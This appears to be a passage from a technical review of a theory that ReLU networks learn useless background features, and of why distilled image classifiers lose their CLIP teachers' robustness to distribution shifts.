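Suppose that the shift exactly reverses the background, so that the new strengths are distributed like the old ones with a minus sign. A positive test example then has the form

(sum over core features of *z*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ) − (sum over background features of *z*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ)

and a negative training example has the form

−(sum over core features of *z*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ) + (sum over background features of *z*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ)

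A positive test example therefore has the same distribution as a negative training example multiplied by −1. Multiplying an input by −1 reverses the sign of every pre-activation, because these networks have no biases. So a neuron is active on positive test examples exactly as often as it is inactive on negative training examples.

As a result, the activity of the selective neurons in Theorem 4.1 still favours the right label after the mirrored shift. Positive-class neurons are almost always silent on negative training examples, so they are almost always active on positive test examples. Negative-class neurons are almost always active on negative training examples, so they are almost always silent on positive test examples. The selectivity that lets background weight build up also keeps a mirrored background from silencing the neurons of the right class. In the network with 10 background features,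 the pre-activation of −10 on the wrong class in training becomes 10 on the right class after the shift.

Theorem 4.1 covers only a fixed share of the neurons, so this does not by itself determine the predicted label. But another lemma shows that the average pre-activation on the wrong class falls in every neuron as long as the neuron is still sometimes active on that class. Zhang and colleagues use it to argue that all neurons become inactive almost all the time on the wrong class. If so, a mirrored shift leaves every neuron active on its own class.

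However, some neurons may be inactive on both classes in training, and the mirrored shift makes them active on both. For example, a neuron with a core part of 2 and a background part of −5 has a training pre-activation of −3 on its own class and −7 on the other. After the shift, these become 7 and 3. On a positive example, such a neuron adds 7 to the evidence for the right label if it belongs to the positive class, or 3 to the evidence for the wrong label if it belongs to the negative class. If both classes have the same number of these neurons, their combined effect still favours the right label.

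A mirrored shift should therefore reduce the margin but cause few wrong labels, as long as the core part is clearly larger than the background part. A selective neuron stops activating only if the background becomes more strongly negative than it was positive in training. In the network with 100 background features, a mirrored shift would leave a pre-activation of 15 − 8 = 7. The neuron stops activating only when the average background strength drops below −0.375, which is almost twice the training average in magnitude.

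The outcome is less clear when there are as many background features as core features. Zhang and colleagues use 32 of each in their simulations, with an exactly mirrored shift. A selective neuron's background part can then grow almost as large as its core part, so its average pre-activation on the wrong class is only a little below zero. After the shift, its average pre-activation on its own class is only a little above zero. This leaves almost no margin, so small differences between neurons could determine the predicted label.

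### How the proof works

The ID half of the proof is by contradiction. After the number of steps in Theorem 4.2, the theorem on learned features, the average margin has reached constant size. Zhang and colleagues then extend training by a factor of about √(log *m*). If a fixed share of examples still had a loss above zero, the gradient would keep raising the average margin until it reached the order of √(log *m*). By a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its average, the chance of a margin below 1 would then be at most on the order of 1/√*m*. That contradicts the assumption, so the ID risk must tend to zero.

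By Theorem 4.2, a fixed share of the neurons for each class have a background sum of size Θ̃(1). Changing the average background strengths from positive to negative lowers these neurons' activations by a similar amount. Each neuron has an output weight of size 1/*m*, and the number of these neurons is proportional to *m*, so the network's output on their class also changes by Θ̃(1). Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the OOD risk is Θ̃(1).

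The paragraph does not show that the hinge loss rises by as much as the margin falls. A fall in the margin raises the loss only if it leaves the margin below 1, and the paragraph does not compare the size of the fall with the margin before the shift.

### The logarithmic factors

The logarithmic factors turn out to matter a great deal. The theory assumes about *d*₀/log *d*₀ background features, so their share of all features shrinks as the model grows. A bound that is not in the paper shows what follows:

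1. One training step changes a neuron's weight on any single feature by at most *η*/*m*, apart from weight decay, which only shrinks it. Over the whole of training, the change is therefore at most of order √(log *m*)/*d*₀.
2. The shift changes each background strength by at most 2. Adding up all the background features, it changes a neuron's pre-activation by at most the order of √(log *m*)/log *d*₀. The random starting weights add a term that also tends to zero.
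3. The theory limits *m* to a power of *d*₀, so log *m* is at most a constant times log *d*₀. The change in the pre-activation is then at most of order 1/√(log *d*₀), which tends to zero.
4. The network's output changes by no more than the largest change in any neuron's pre-activation, and the hinge loss changes by no more than the output. So the OOD risk exceeds the ID risk by an amount that also tends to zero.

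The notation Θ̃(1) allows this, because the factors it hides can shrink as well as grow. But under the theorem's own assumptions, the OOD risk and the OOD error rate both tend to zero as the model grows. The same bound shows that, in a large enough model of this kind, the background part becomes negligible next to the core part, so the shift cannot stop the selective neurons from activating.

The decline is very slow. With a million features, *d*₀/log *d*₀ is about 72,000, or one background feature for every 13 core features. If all weights and average strengths are equal, a mirrored shift lowers the output of a selective network by about 14%. After the shift, an example has a loss above zero only if its training margin was below about 1.17. Hinge-loss training can easily leave margins in that range, so the loss of a model this size could still rise clearly.

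The harm vanishes because the share of background features vanishes. The proof uses this vanishing share to ensure that the core part dominates, but the coupling does not depend on it. If a quarter of the features are background, as in the network with 30 core and 10 background features, a mirrored shift halves the margin regardless of the total number of features. The examples and the gradient calculation make lasting harm plausible in that case, but Theorem 4.3 does not prove it.

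### Refitting the output layer

If the hidden neurons mix core and background features, refitting the output layer might still separate them. Last-layer retraining, a repair method, does this refitting by freezing the hidden weights and training only the output weights. Whether it can separate the features depends on which neurons are still active.

Suppose two positive-class neurons both have a core part of 15, but one has a weight of 1 on each of 10 background features and the other has a weight of 0.6. With an average background strength of 0.5, they output 20 and 18. If the output layer multiplies these by −3 and 5, the result is −60 + 90 = 30. If the background strength shifts to −0.5, the neurons output 10 and 12, and the result is still −30 + 60 = 30. The background contributions cancel at any strength that leaves both neurons active.

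Cancelling the background this way requires neurons that mix the two kinds of feature in different proportions. In the theory, selective neurons of the same class receive nearly the same update at every step, so they end up similar, and much of the difference between them comes from their random starting weights. Cancelling the background may then take large output weights of opposite signs, which also magnify any noise. Refitting also needs examples with varied backgrounds, because on data with the original background, an output layer that adds 20 and 18 classifies just as well as one that cancels the background.

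A linear network does not have the problem of silent neurons. *NeuronTune* (2025) analyses refitting in a two-layer linear model, with data in which the background is correlated with the label. The best refitted output layer gives the background a total weight proportional to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of refitting examples in which the background agrees with the label. With balanced data, *p* is 1/2 and the total weight is zero, although the hidden weights still contain the background.

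A ReLU layer can lose information that no output layer can recover. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) studies when the input of such a layer can be reconstructed from its output. Apart from some technical conditions on the set of possible inputs, this is possible if and only if, for every input, the weight vectors of the active neurons span the whole input space. If they fail to span it for some input, there is a direction that no active neuron responds to, and a small movement from that input along this direction leaves the layer's output unchanged.

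A classifier only has to recover the label, not reconstruct the whole input, but its output layer must do so with the same weights for every input. The reconstruction formulas of Haider and colleagues, by contrast, depend on which neurons are active. So even if a layer preserves all the information, a refitted output layer may not be able to remove the background.

In the network with 100 background features, refitting the output layer fails after the severe shift. On a positive example, the average pre-activations are −21 for the positive-class neurons and −51 for the negative-class ones, and on a negative example the two values are swapped, so practically every neuron outputs zero for both classes. Any output layer, even one that has a bias and is trained on shifted examples, therefore gives the same answer for both classes and has an accuracy of 50%.

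A real network would probably contain some neurons with negative background weights, which become more active when the background turns negative. If such a neuron's core part is 3 and its background part is −2 in training, the same shift changes the background part to 9. The neuron then passes on 12 for its own class and 6 for the other, so a refitted output layer could use it to tell the classes apart. The proof does not show how many such neurons remain after training.

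## Does it happen in simulations and in deep networks?

A simulation can track every neuron in a small network, including those the proof does not track. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 256 hidden neurons on artificial data with 32 core and 32 background features in a 256-dimensional input space. In training, they drew every feature's strength uniformly from 0 to 1. For the OOD test, they drew the background strengths uniformly from −1 to 0 and kept the same distribution for the core strengths. They used SGD with batches of 1,000 examples and set both the step size and weight decay to 0.001.

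The ReLU network's ID loss quickly fell close to zero, while its OOD loss stayed high. Its weights grew along both the core and the background features. Zhang and colleagues tracked ten randomly chosen neurons, and each ended up with a positive average pre-activation on at most one class. The linear network put no weight on the background features, and its loss was low on both distributions.

These runs fall outside the conditions of the theorems, which require more than 4,000 input dimensions for 64 features and more core features than background features. The effect appeared anyway, so those conditions are probably needed only for the proof. The runs are weak evidence about weight decay, because they used a decay of 0.001, far below the theoretical limit of about 0.24 for a network of this size, ignoring constants.

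Zhang and colleagues report only loss for these simulations, not accuracy. A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that loss can be high even when the network classifies most examples correctly. Suppose all neurons of a class have the same weights, are active on 10% of the other class in training, and give an average output of 1.5 on their own class. The test background mirrors the training background, so after the shift these neurons are active on 90% of their own class, but their average output falls to about 0.15. The average loss is then about 0.85, close to the loss of 1 for a network that always outputs zero. Yet the output has the right sign on 90% of the examples and is zero on the rest.

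In a second task, the network had to output the strengths of all the core features instead of a label. These strengths would be an ideal representation for OOD generalisation because they exclude the background. Even with this target, the ReLU network learned weights on the background features and had a high OOD loss.

The linear network again learned no background features, but this result doesn't fit the task as the paper describes it. The paper gives the target as the strengths *z*ⱼ, which are positive for both classes, while the input contains *y* · *z*ⱼ. A linear network without biases cannot remove the sign *y*, so its best fit would put weight on the background features to output the average strength of 0.5. The reported result makes sense if the target in the actual runs was *y* · *z*ⱼ.

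### Other labels, optimisers and activation functions

Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the core features of the two classes come from balls of radius 1 and 2. The label then depends on the size of the core part instead of its sign, and no linear classifier can predict it well. They trained the weights and biases of both layers, using AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of SGD. They compared ReLU, GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), sigmoid (which rises from 0 to 1) and tanh (which rises from −1 to 1) as activation functions.

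With all four functions, the average weight along the background features grew and the OOD loss was large. These experiments also measured loss, not accuracy.

The sigmoid and tanh results add the most, because neither function has zero slope for all negative inputs, as the ReLU does. Both flatten out at each end. An example changes a neuron's weights in proportion to the function's slope at its pre-activation, and both functions have the same slope at 2 as at −2. In the original task, a neuron with average pre-activations of 2 on one class and −2 on the other would give both classes about equal influence, and their effects on the background weights would cancel. In the harder task, the classes are not mirror images of each other and the biases can shift a neuron's pre-activations off centre, so this balance need not hold. In general, the mechanism requires a slope that differs between the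 classes, and a ReLU that is active for one class and inactive for the other is the extreme case.

Zhang and colleagues changed the task, the optimiser and the biases together, so their runs do not show whether a tanh network would learn the background in the original task. The runs also include no linear network for comparison, because one could not solve the harder task. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compares linear, ReLU and tanh networks on the same data with the same starting weights. The ReLU and tanh networks relied more than the linear ones on a feature that was strong but less reliable than the core feature. This supports the role of the non-linearity, although that feature, unlike the background, predicted the label.

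### Activation rates in deep networks

In a deep network trained on photographs, we don't know which directions correspond to core and background features, so we can't measure the weight along them. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for activation asymmetry, which the mechanism depends on. They examined ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. Both had learned to imitate CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images.

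The test images came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. For each class, Zhang and colleagues computed how often the units in one activation layer of each block of layers were active, averaged over all units in that layer. In the trained networks, this average rate was close to zero for most classes and high for a few.

In the earlier blocks of ResNet-50, this pattern appeared only after training. In its later blocks and in every block of ViT-B/16, the pattern was already present in networks with random weights, so the measurement cannot show that training creates the asymmetry in those layers. The mechanism could still operate there, because the push on the background depends on the asymmetry and not on how it arose. A network that is asymmetric from the start could build up background weight from the first training step.

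Averaging over a whole layer can also hide the asymmetry in single neurons that the theory describes. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each active on a different one of the 1,000 classes, every neuron is as selective as it can be, but all the classes have the same average rate of 0.1%. If two classes do have different average rates, though, at least some neurons must respond to them differently, so the measure doesn't show asymmetry where there is none.

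The paper's formula for the activation rate appears to contain a small error. It counts a unit as active when its output is zero or more, which is true of every ReLU output. The reported rates vary, so the computation presumably used a stricter condition.

### Neuron selectivity

Zhang and colleagues also calculated a selectivity score for each neuron:

selectivity = (*μ*_max − *μ*) / (|*μ*_max| + |*μ*| + *ε*)

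Here *μ*_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, *μ* is the mean of its averages over all classes, and *ε* is a millionth, included to prevent division by zero. A neuron scores 0 if it responds equally to every class and about 0.998 if it responds to only one class out of 1,000.

The student networks had considerably higher average selectivity than networks with random weights. The mechanism requires this, but we would expect it in any network that has learned to classify, because its late layers have to respond differently to different classes. The selectivity score doesn't measure what makes a neuron respond, so a neuron that detects only core features can score as high as one that also detects background features.

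Selectivity was lower on OOD data, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to background changes that reduce activation. In simple cases, however, reducing activation need not lower their selectivity score. In the earlier example, a neuron's activation falls from 20 to 10 on its own class and stays at zero on the other. With two classes, the score is 10/30 before the shift and 5/15 after it, so it remains one third. If a neuron instead averages 20 and 8 on the two classes and the background change reduces both by 5, the score rises from 0.18 to 0.25. The score does drop to zero if activation falls to zero on both classes.

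A drop in average selectivity is therefore consistent with the theory if the shift silences many neurons completely. But it is also consistent with any other change that makes the network respond more similarly to different classes, including damage to the core features.

Negative activations cause a further problem. If *μ* is below zero and *μ*_max is above it, the score is almost exactly 1, even if the classes differ only slightly. Zhang and colleagues computed the score from the output of a final pooling layer for the ResNet and from GELU units for the ViT. Both can produce negative values, so some of the high scores may be due more to the formula than to the network.

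### Heatmaps

Grad-CAM draws a heatmap over an image to show which regions contributed to a classification. It takes the activation maps of a late layer, weights each one by how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on it, and adds them up. Weaker activations generally make a weaker heatmap, so the theory predicts that when a changed background reduces the activation of the neurons that detect an object, the object will fade from the heatmap.

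Zhang and colleagues compared heatmaps for CLIP and one of its students on DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in several styles. They used 40 classes, with clip art, paintings and photographs as ID data and sketches as OOD data. The student's heatmaps were concentrated on the object in ID images, but less so in sketches.

Turning a photograph into a sketch removes colour and texture as well as scenery, and some of that may be core information, such as the stripes that help identify a tiger. The heatmap would therefore also fade if the network had relied on features missing from the sketch, even if it had never used the background.

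In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints an image in a different style, to alter ID images by adjustable amounts. The heatmaps looked similar to those for natural OOD images, but the researchers judged this by eye and did not report how the error rate changed with the amount of style transfer. They describe the method as changing only the background features, but it also alters texture. Hermann and Lampinen cite evidence that standard ImageNet networks classify objects more by texture than by shape. For such a network, a new style may change the features it uses to predict the label.

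Heatmaps have a more general weakness as evidence of what a network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each class, so it did not. The third had no watermarks in training. They then ran five explanation methods on test images with and without the watermark.

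The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance that the methods assigned to the watermarked area. Whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained at most 3%. Even in networks trained without watermarks, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. Clark and colleagues conclude that how much a feature stands out in the image (its salience) affects these methods' results more than what the network has learned from it.

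The finding may not fully apply to Grad-CAM, which was not one of the five methods and works on the coarse activation maps of a late layer. It still makes the fading heatmaps harder to interpret, because a sketch differs from a photograph in its contrast and edges. Comparing the student with its teacher, CLIP, partly addresses this problem. Both networks received the same images, so salience alone cannot explain why the student's heatmaps faded more. The difference must come from the networks, but we cannot tell from the heatmaps whether coupling is the cause.

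### The red border

In the red-border experiment, everyone can see which feature is useless. Zhang and colleagues added red borders to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and shrank each bordered picture back to its original size. They then trained one ResNet-32, a smaller convolutional network, on these images and another on the originals, and visualised what the filters in the 31st layer respond to.

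The red areas in the visualisations had no obvious geometric pattern, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to random cropping and flipping of the images during training. The two training sets differed systematically only in the border and the size of the picture inside it, so the colour difference between the two networks' features is good evidence that a deep network can learn a useless colour.

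It is weaker evidence for the theory's particular mechanism. The border is perpendicular to the picture only across the whole image, but a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position. So a filter that helps to recognise a red truck will also respond to a red border, even if the border never influenced its training. In such a network, overlap between features can add to any effect of activation asymmetry.

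Both networks also had adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Visualisations of such networks tend to be easier to read, but networks with ordinary training may learn the border to a different degree.

Zhang and colleagues report no OOD accuracy for this experiment, so it shows that the network learned the colour but not whether this did any harm. They could have tested whether the learned red affects predictions by repainting the border another colour at test time and counting the errors.

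### What would a decisive experiment look like?

A decisive experiment would test all three parts of the mechanism together in one deep network. Researchers would add a fixed pattern to every training image, varying its strength from image to image independently of the label. They would train several networks, changing only the pattern's average strength between them, then weaken, remove and reverse the pattern at test time.

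For each network, they would measure the error rate and the weight on the pattern. In the first layer, they can read that weight directly from the weight lists. In later layers, they would instead measure how much a neuron's pre-activation changes when the pattern becomes slightly stronger. If the theory is right, this sensitivity should grow with the pattern's average strength in training, and so should the error rate when the pattern reverses.

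Two comparisons would help to rule out other causes. The network should give much less weight to a pattern whose average strength is zero. Testing a network trained without any pattern would show how much harm comes just from putting something unfamiliar into the test images.

Some studies nearly match one part of this design. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* varied how strongly a less reliable feature appeared in the training data relative to the core feature. When the less reliable feature was strong enough, networks could prefer it to the core one. However, it always agreed with the label more often than chance, so its influence may come from spurious correlation.

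*CNS-Bench* (2025) varies strength at test time instead, using generated images with increasing amounts of fog, snow and other disturbances. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell gradually, with a drop starting at strength 2 on a scale up to 3, and fog reduced it most. A graded test like this would suit the decisive experiment, but *CNS-Bench* did not vary the strength of the background in training.

In *ICONIC-444* (2026), the background is close to useless for predicting the class. The dataset contains 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine, which photographs falling objects against a blue light. A network that the researchers trained on backgrounds alone did no better than guessing. They also cut out the objects and placed them on a uniform blue. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images scored 95.60% on originals and 91.35% on these cut-outs, so its error rate almost doubled.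 A network trained on cut-outs scored 94.97% on them, which shows that they still contained nearly all the information needed to classify the objects.

The researchers conclude that the network does not use the background. The drop of about four points casts some doubt on this, but it is not clear evidence of accompaniment. The original background was already an almost uniform blue, so its average strength barely changed. Cutting out an object can also add artificial edges or remove faint parts of its outline, which could worsen the performance of a network trained on the originals.

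The watermark study by Clark and colleagues is the closest match from 2026, because it includes a watermark that is independent of the label and measures performance when the watermark disappears. Its score is the percent chance that the network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, so random guessing scores 50.

| Watermark in training | Score with watermarks on half of each class | Score without watermarks |
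|---|---|---|
| On half of each class | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| None | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The network trained with the useless watermark did not get worse when the watermark disappeared. Clark and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment, in which they changed the lightness of whole images. A network trained on darkened and brightened images in both classes scored 89.1 on such images and 89.6 on unaltered ones.

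These results are at most weak evidence against accompaniment, because neither test is severe. Half of the training images had no watermark, so the network had trained on many examples of the condition it was later tested on. The lightness changes went in both directions equally often, so they averaged zero. The bottom row of the table shows why a comparison network is necessary, since a watermark that the network had never seen, and so could not have learned, still lowered its score by 2.7 points.

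With a few changes, this design could provide the missing test. The watermark would have to appear in every training image, with a different average strength for each network, and the test images would have to be darker in that area instead of brighter. The experiment would also have to measure how strongly the neurons respond to the watermark, whereas Clark and colleagues measured how much importance explanation methods assigned to it.

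## Does it explain why a student network loses its teacher's robustness?

Zhang and colleagues developed their theory partly to explain a failure they had found in real image classifiers. They trained new networks to imitate the internal outputs of a robust network, but the new networks still did much worse than the original when the images changed. Accompaniment is one possible cause, but the original network had also trained on far more varied images, which may explain much of the difference.

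### Copying a robust teacher

Many methods for improving OOD generalisation add a term to the training loss that should lead to better representations. When such a method fails, the added term may be a poor one. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using representation distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the internal outputs of a teacher network that already has good representations.

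For the ImageNet experiments, the teachers were five versions of CLIP, and the procedure had four steps:

1. Build a student with the same architecture as the teacher and random starting weights.
2. Train the student on ImageNet's training images to minimise the squared distance between its representations and the teacher's.
3. Freeze both networks and train a separate linear probe on each one's representations, using the labelled ImageNet training images.
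4. Test both probes on new ImageNet images and on five OOD test sets.

The teacher and student are the same size, so the student can't fail for lack of capacity. Neither the student nor the probes train on images from the OOD test sets.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other collections. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and its OOD images come from a different hospital. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and its OOD photographs come from new cameras. For DomainNet, the OOD data were again sketches. The iWildCam teacher was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, rather than CLIP.

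| Data and network | Teacher ID | Student ID | Teacher OOD | Student OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50 | 70.37 | 69.85 | 39.42 | 31.63 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN101 | 72.33 | 72.28 | 45.27 | 35.18 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50x4 | 76.18 | 76.25 | 51.45 | 41.40 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50x16 | 80.24 | 79.65 | 60.61 | 48.26 |
| ImageNet, CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 79.40 | 73.58 | 57.59 | 37.14 |
| Camelyon17, CLIP-ViT-B/16 | 98.22 | 98.28 | 92.88 | 89.83 |
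| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 49.30 | 32.32 | 32.46 | 13.83 |
| DomainNet, CLIP-RN50 | 87.02 | 77.91 | 82.58 | 64.78 |

RN stands for ResNet, and RN50x4 and RN50x16 are larger versions of ResNet-50. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for iWildCam, which uses macro F1. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score for each species, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

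On ImageNet, the four ResNet students came within 0.6 points of their teachers on ID images but fell 8 to 12 points behind on OOD images. The size of the loss depended strongly on the test set:

| OOD test set | Contents | Average loss of the four ResNet students |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's | 1.1 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles | 6.6 |
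| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 13.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings and cartoons | 15.8 |

### Effective robustness

Networks with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, so a raw OOD score does not show whether a network is unusually robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduces a measure that allows for this:

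effective robustness = OOD accuracy − *β*(ID accuracy)

Here *β* is the OOD accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ID accuracy. It comes from a curve fitted to many models trained without special robustness measures. A network with zero effective robustness does as well on OOD data as expected from its ID accuracy.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the ImageNet students closed about half of the average gap in effective robustness between standard models and the CLIP teachers. The students on iWildCam and DomainNet did worse.

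A comparison with an ordinary ResNet-50 gives a similar result. In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) list one with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.1%, almost the same as the RN50x4 teacher and student. Averaged over the OOD sets other than ObjectNet, which they do not report, the ordinary network scores 30.8%, the student 41.1% and the teacher 52.1%. The student closes 48% of the gap between the ordinary network and the teacher. ImageNet-A raises this figure, because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, and the ordinary network scores zero on it. Without that set, the student closes 41% of the gap.

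So copying good representations made the students more robust than ordinary training would have, but we need to explain why the rest of the teacher's advantage did not transfer.

Effective robustness also helps to interpret the ViT-B/16 pair, whose student scored 5.8 points lower than its teacher on ID images and 20.5 points lower on OOD images (37.1% against 57.6%). A rough interpolation between the ResNet teachers, which is not in the paper, suggests that a CLIP teacher with the student's ID accuracy of 73.6% would score about 47% on OOD images. So about half of the OOD loss would be expected from the lower ID accuracy, and the other half, about 10 points, is similar to what the ResNet students lost.

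### Did the students succeed in copying?

Zhang and colleagues argue that distillation itself did not fail, because the students' ID performance was similar to the teachers'. Performance was similar for the four ResNets on ImageNet and for Camelyon17, but the students were 6 to 17 points behind on ID data for ViT-B/16, iWildCam and DomainNet. On iWildCam, the student was 17.0 points behind on familiar cameras and 18.6 points behind on new ones. Because the gap was nearly as large on familiar cameras, the iWildCam result is weak evidence of a separate loss of robustness.

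On DomainNet, the student lost more on sketches (17.8 points) than on ID images (9.1 points), but the poor ID result means that it had not learned to do what its teacher did. Zhang and colleagues also tried two larger CLIP teachers there. Those students did worse on both ID and OOD data, probably because DomainNet is too small to distil larger models.

A student can match its teacher's ID accuracy without copying the teacher's representations. Each network gets its own probe, which adapts to that network's representations and needs only the information that separates the classes in the training data. Suppose one direction in the teacher's representation hardly varies among photographs but varies a lot among sketches. If the student gets that direction wrong, its training error rises only slightly and its ID accuracy need not fall, but the mistake could matter a great deal for sketches.

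Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability*, measured how closely students match CLIP. They calculated the angle between the student's and the teacher's representations of the same image, which would be zero for a perfect copy. When a ResNet-50 learned to copy CLIP's ResNet-50, the average angle was 28° on a collection of food photographs and 34° on a collection of scenes, so equal capacity was not enough for a close match. Both collections are much smaller than ImageNet, so the students in Zhang and colleagues' study may have come closer, but that study does not report the distance.

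A closer match does not always generalise better, either. Li and colleagues compared two ways of adding the teacher's representations to ordinary training. One penalised the squared distance to the teacher. The other only required each representation to be closer to the teacher's representation of the same image than to its representations of other images. On the food photographs, the second method left a larger angle between student and teacher, 69° instead of 39°, but its students were better at recognising classes that had not appeared in training, averaging 19.8% accuracy over six collections, compared with 15.3%. New classes are a different kind of shift from new backgrounds, but the result suggests that preserving the relations between images can matter more than matching each representation exactly.

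### Other distillation studies

Zhou and colleagues found a larger loss of robustness with a different form of distillation. Using only ImageNet, they trained a smaller student, ViT-B/16, to match both the true labels and the class probabilities of its teacher, CLIP-ViT-L/14.

| Test set | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.7 | 51.5 |
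| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 64.2 | 16.0 |

This student is smaller than its teacher, so limited capacity may add to the loss of robustness. The pattern is still close to that of Zhang and colleagues, with little difference on ImageNet and the largest differences on renditions, sketches and difficult photographs.

Distillation does not always make a pre-trained student more robust. Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues, in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification*, distilled CLIP into a ViT-B/16 already trained on ImageNet. They used five image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches, and tested on a domain left out of training. The distilled students averaged 71.8% accuracy on the unseen domains, compared with 72.0% for students with ordinary training. The researchers attribute the lack of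 benefit to the small amount of data, since some of these collections have only about 10,000 images.

However, these students did not do worse than their teacher overall. CLIP averaged 70.6% without any training on the collections. It scored only 34.1% on wildlife-camera photographs, compared with the student's 48.4%, and this offset the student's losses elsewhere. A student can lose robustness only where its teacher is robust, as on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where CLIP scored 96.5% and the student 91.5%.

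Addepalli and colleagues also found that the classifier on top of the representations can lower accuracy on unseen domains. They kept CLIP's image encoder frozen, so the image representations stayed the same, and compared two ways of classifying them. Comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a dog" gave an average accuracy of 73.7% on the unseen domains of four collections. Comparing it with the average representation of each class in the training domains gave 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues likewise fitted their probes to ID images only, so their OOD scores reflect the probe as well as the representations. They did this for both teacher and student, but the probe may lower one network's score more than the other's.

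More recent work has not solved the problem. *CLIP-RD* (2026) improves on an earlier method of distilling CLIP by 1.1 to 2.0 points on shifted versions of ImageNet, a small gain compared with the losses above. In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025), stronger CLIP teachers did not improve small students that answer questions about images.

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) tests distillation in newer models that read charts. After a small model learned from a larger Qwen3-VL model on 300 questions from one chart collection, its accuracy on two other collections rose from 25.8% to 28.5% and from 27.6% to 31.7%. The teacher scored 41.2% and 40.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions worked about as well. The student was far behind its teacher from the start, so these results show that little ability transferred, but they do not separate robustness from general ability.

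A similar problem occurs with adversarial robustness, which is resistance to small misleading changes. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training examples that the student cannot learn robustly. If the teacher gives confident answers on these examples, the student memorises noise, which eventually outweighs the useful signal. Neither study tests natural shifts such as sketches, but Lee and Chung's work shows that a student can lack its teacher's robustness for reasons other than feature accompaniment.

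### Spurious correlations

A teacher's representations may contain spurious correlations, which the student would then copy. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that it can't explain why the student is less robust than its teacher, because the same correlations would harm the teacher about as much.

The argument deals only with correlations already in the teacher. The student can also learn new ones from its own training images. Suppose one of the teacher's outputs is high for cows and depends only on the animal. The student learns to match that output for each photograph, but its training target doesn't show which part of the photograph the output depends on. If most of the cows in its training images stand on grass, the student can partly predict the output from the grass. A student that does this would do well on new photographs of the same kind but worse than its teacher on a cow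 at the beach.

This possibility applies to all the collections in the experiment, because the background may depend on the content in any of them. The distillation results therefore do not rule out spurious correlations as a cause of the gap.

### Freedom outside the training images

The distillation loss compares student and teacher only on the training images. Many functions can match the teacher on photographs but differ from it on sketches, and the loss does not favour the teacher's function over these.

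Accompaniment is a more specific version of this explanation. In the artificial data of Zhang and colleagues, the background strengths are never negative in training, so the student gets no examples with a negative background. A linear network that matches a linear target throughout the training range also matches it outside that range, but a ReLU network can match the training data and still change its behaviour when the background turns negative. The training loss does not rule this out, and accompaniment describes one way in which training can produce it.

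Accompaniment occurred in simulations even when the target was only the core strengths, so a perfect target does not prevent it. The real students' lower selectivity and faded heatmaps are less direct evidence of accompaniment.

A wider range of training images helps, as it should if missing images are the main problem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DIME-FM*, distilled CLIP-ViT-L/14 into a smaller ViT-B/32 that started from random weights, using 40 million varied images. Their best student averaged 50.2% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 48.6% for OpenAI's own CLIP model of the same size, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of images, the student's robustness followed that number more closely than it followed ImageNet accuracy.

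A student with random starting weights can therefore become as robust as a CLIP model of the same size. But its training images came from large public collections, which probably contained some of the same kinds of images as the test sets.

Zhou and colleagues widened the range of images without collecting new ones. They altered ImageNet photographs in ways that increased the teacher's error, used an image generator to turn the alterations into more natural-looking ones, and kept only the images that the teacher still classified correctly. They then compared students that had the teacher's outputs, the altered images or both:

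| Training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs on original images | 51.5 | 34.7 | 16.0 |
| Altered images without a teacher | 51.7 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
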